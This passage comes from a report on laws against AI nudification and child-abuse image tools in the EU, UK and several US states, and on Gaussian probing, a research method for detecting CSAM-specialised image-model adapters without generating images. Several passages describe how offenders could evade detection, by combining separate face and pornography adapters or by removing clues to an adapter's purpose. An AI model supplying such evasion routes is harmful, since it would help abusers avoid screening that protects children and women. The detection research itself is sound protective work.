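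The requirement for safeguards is also hard for open models to meet. TechCentral.ie's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples, and both work best when the model runs on a company's own servers. A developer also cannot correct reported misuse of downloaded copies. Filtering the training data is probably the best safeguard available to an open-weight developer, but under a strict reading, even that might not "reliably" prevent abuse once people had shared adapters for the model.

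This uncertainty could discourage careful developers more than careless ones. A small open-source group that wants to obey the law does not know whether filtering is enough, so it may decide not to publish a useful model. The fines for such a group are smaller than they first appear. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains that large companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized firms face whichever is lower. A start-up with €500,000 in turnover could be fined at most €35,000, and a company with €100 billion could be fined up to €7 billion.

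The Commission has published draft guidelines on the new bans and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The final version could clarify when weights count as part of a system and which changes by users are significant. It may not end the uncertainty, because the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, which the new guidelines will supplement, are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively.

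### Sole intent, design and function in American states

American states have tried at least three tests. Texas forbids people to develop or distribute an AI system with the "sole intent" of producing CSAM or unlawful sexual deepfakes. This wording protects general models almost completely, but may also protect many tools made for abuse. The operator of an undressing website could add a button that changes the colour of a dress and claim a second purpose. A court might not believe the claim, but the state would have to disprove it.

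Tennessee's law makes it a crime to knowingly possess, distribute or produce software specifically designed to create AI-generated CSAM. Having another use for the software does not necessarily excuse its maker, since a tool designed for one purpose can also serve others. The law does not cover tools for making fake nudes of adults, and prosecutors have to find evidence of the design, such as the training images or instructions written for other offenders.

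A nudification bill introduced in Minnesota in 2025 would forbid anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting people use it to undress an identifiable person in a picture. The ban would depend on what a tool does, whatever its purpose, so it would reach an undressing website whose owner claimed to be selling fashion software. It could also reach a general image editor that complies with a request to undress someone.

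The bill as introduced would allow a penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If 1,000 people each misused a downloaded model once, the theoretical maximum would be $500 million. Few open-weight developers could accept that risk, so a law written this way could lead developers to withhold general models even though it doesn't require them to. It would also be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the laws in Texas and Tennessee, because it would restrict more lawful image-making.

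A legislature could also use a fourth test, capability, and forbid any model able to produce the material. None of these laws goes quite that far. This test would be the easiest to apply to a file of weights, but it would also cover most of the capable image models that lack filtering, and perhaps filtered ones that users can retrain. The European conditions include capability but are less strict because they also depend on how easily users get the result and what safeguards the developer has added.

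### Three objects

The table shows how the laws differ in practice by applying each one to the same items. It assumes that every provision is in force as written and that the website digitally undresses images of adults.

| Law | Adapter trained on one real person | Unfiltered general image model | Nudification website |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, CSA images | yes, if made for abuse images of a child | no | only if also made for images of children |
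| UK, intimate images | yes, if a reasonable person would think it is for making nudes | probably not | yes |
| EU | uncertain, since an adapter may not be a system | uncertain, since weights may not be a system | yes |
| Texas | only if abuse is the sole intent | no | only if abuse is the sole intent |
| Tennessee | only if designed for CSAM | no | only if designed for CSAM |
| Minnesota, 2025 bill | probably, if users can undress someone with it | probably, if users can undress someone with it | yes |

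Adapters are the hardest objects to classify, and there are many of them. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 University of Oxford study, counted about 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Ninety-six percent of the variants depicted women. The people depicted ranged from global celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

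Many of the 35,000 variants were presented as tools for making intimate images, but others could serve for fan art or parody. An adapter trained on an actress's red-carpet photographs may produce only clothed pictures until a user combines it with a second adapter trained on pornography. Each file looks fairly innocent by itself. The British offence about adults covers things that facilitate the creation of intimate images, so it could apply to the actress adapter, but prosecutors would need evidence of what it was for.

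That evidence will often come from the page where the maker published the adapter. A title, a tag or a set of sample pictures may show the purpose plainly. Once makers know about the law, they can remove such clues and the adapter will work just as well, but casual offenders will find it harder to locate.

The British offences and the laws of Texas and Tennessee leave a general model alone unless someone adapts or presents it for abuse. They fit the argument that weight restrictions should be narrow. But an offender can lawfully obtain the general model and adapt it for abuse at home, so these laws depend on police finding what the offender made. The European ban and the Minnesota bill might prevent more of this abuse, but only by pressuring developers whose models have many honest users.

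### Detecting specialisation without making images

Testers normally find out what an image model can do by asking it for pictures. With CSAM, even attempting this is a crime in the United States and several other countries. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for testing models without making any images. The researchers come from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, an organisation that works against child sexual abuse.

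The image models they studied begin with random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. At each step, the model's internal layers produce numbers, called activations, that reflect what kind of picture is forming. An adapter changes these activations. If adapters trained on abuse images change them in a similar way, a program can learn to recognise the change before there is a picture. The method, called Gaussian probing, works as follows:

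1. Load the base model with the adapter and give it random noise, without any written request.
2. Record the activations in chosen layers at each step, and never convert the result into an image.
3. Average the activations over all the steps and over many samples of noise.
4. Compare the averages with those of adapters whose training is already known, using a classifier.

In the simplest version, the average for an adapter Δ is

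Φ(Δ) = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(Δ; νⱼ)

where νⱼ is one of m samples of noise, T is the number of steps, and H⁽ᵗ⁾ is the list of activations at step t. The classifier therefore sees a summary of how the adapter affects the model's calculations, not the adapter's own numbers.

The researchers had good reason to ignore the adapter's own numbers, because a classifier that used them could succeed by recognising the adapter's size, which an offender could easily disguise. Among the more than 1,000 adapters they collected from Civitai, explicit ones tended to be larger, with a median rank (a measure of size) of 64, compared with 32 for ordinary ones.

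To imitate such an offender, they rescaled the adapters so that size no longer helped identify the explicit ones. They measured accuracy with a score that is 1 if the classifier always ranks explicit adapters above ordinary ones and 0.5 if it guesses. The direct method's score fell from 0.920 to 0.832, while Gaussian probing's rose slightly, from 0.924 to 0.943. This is encouraging, but rescaling is only one way to disguise an adapter.

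Suriyakumar and colleagues then tested the method on adapters specialised for CSAM. They accessed the adapters through authorised organisations and did not handle the underlying abuse images. The classifier recognised every adapter. The last column below, calculated from the sample sizes, gives the highest rate of missed adapters consistent with a perfect result at the 95 percent confidence level.

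| Base model | CSAM adapters tested | Recognised | Possible rate of missed adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 18 | 18 | up to 15 percent |
| SDXL | 34 | 34 | up to 8 percent |
| FLUX.1-dev | 74 | 74 | up to 4 percent |

Even these limits hold only if future adapters resemble those in the samples. The researchers caution that their results show the categories can be separated in their data, not that detection would be nearly perfect in practice.

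False alarms are a bigger problem for a large site. The classifier wrongly labelled fewer than 1 percent of ordinary adapters as CSAM-specialised with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, but 4.21 percent with FLUX.1-dev. It also flagged about 2 to 4 percent of adapters trained on adult pornography. The researchers suspect that some of the flagged pornography adapters did have CSAM in their training data.

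Suppose users upload 100,000 adapters in a month, 100 of them specialised for CSAM. A classifier that catches all 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce 1,099 alarms, of which 9 percent are correct. If it wrongly flags 4 percent of the rest, fewer than 3 percent of its roughly 4,100 alarms will be correct. A site can reasonably hold back flagged files while moderators look at their descriptions and the uploader's other files. An alarm alone would not justify a conviction, so police would need other evidence, such as the training images or messages about the adapter's purpose.

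The method also detects only adapters trained directly on the forbidden material. An offender could avoid it by combining an adapter of a child's face, trained on ordinary photographs, with another trained on adult pornography, because neither file contains what the classifier has learned to recognise. Gaussian probing is therefore most useful against adapters like those made from Olivia's recordings. It could let hosting sites screen uploads for these without waiting for a complaint or breaking the law, which they have not been able to do before.

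### The first days of enforcement

The German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the first day of the European ban, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico. Most of these operators had therefore not withdrawn voluntarily. It was too early to judge whether the ban would fail, since no authority could have investigated and fined them by then.

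Enforcement depends mainly on national authorities, but fifteen months after the deadline for appointing them, 14 of the EU's 27 members still had no permanent regulator for the AI Act. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had appointed none, and the other eleven had made only temporary appointments. Attack of the Fanboy also relays a warning from Tech Policy Press that many authorities may not have the legal powers they need. The Brussels Times reports that victims and organisations can enforce the rules directly in court without waiting for a regulator, and can also file complaints.

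A court order will achieve little if nobody can find the operator. The companies behind the CrushAI apps were in Hong Kong and mainland China, and an operator with no assets in Europe can ignore even a large fine. Bruna Martins dos Santos of the human rights organisation Witness wants authorities to supervise the whole distribution chain, including app stores, platforms and payment services. Eighty-one members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to investigate advertising services and app stores as well as AI providers. The Commission has taken a first step with its requests to Apple, Google and Meta, so enforcing a ban on tools already relies partly on use-based regulation.

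Victims may also have trouble proving that the ban applies to them. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, objects that the ban protects adults only if they are identifiable, which she thinks is too strict a requirement. Colleagues might still recognise a woman whose face an app has changed slightly, but she might struggle to prove to an official that she is identifiable. Silvia Semenzin, who co-wrote the study of Hugging Face's Spaces, argues that whoever makes or shares an image should have to prove consent, instead of the victim having to prove there was none.

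Philipp Hacker, a law professor at the European University Viadrina, told Entrevue that the ban would make such images harder to create and should at least force large companies to think more about safeguards. The second effect is more likely, because a company like xAI, whose Grok scandal prompted the ban, could lose European customers and revenue, while an anonymous website can reopen under a new name.
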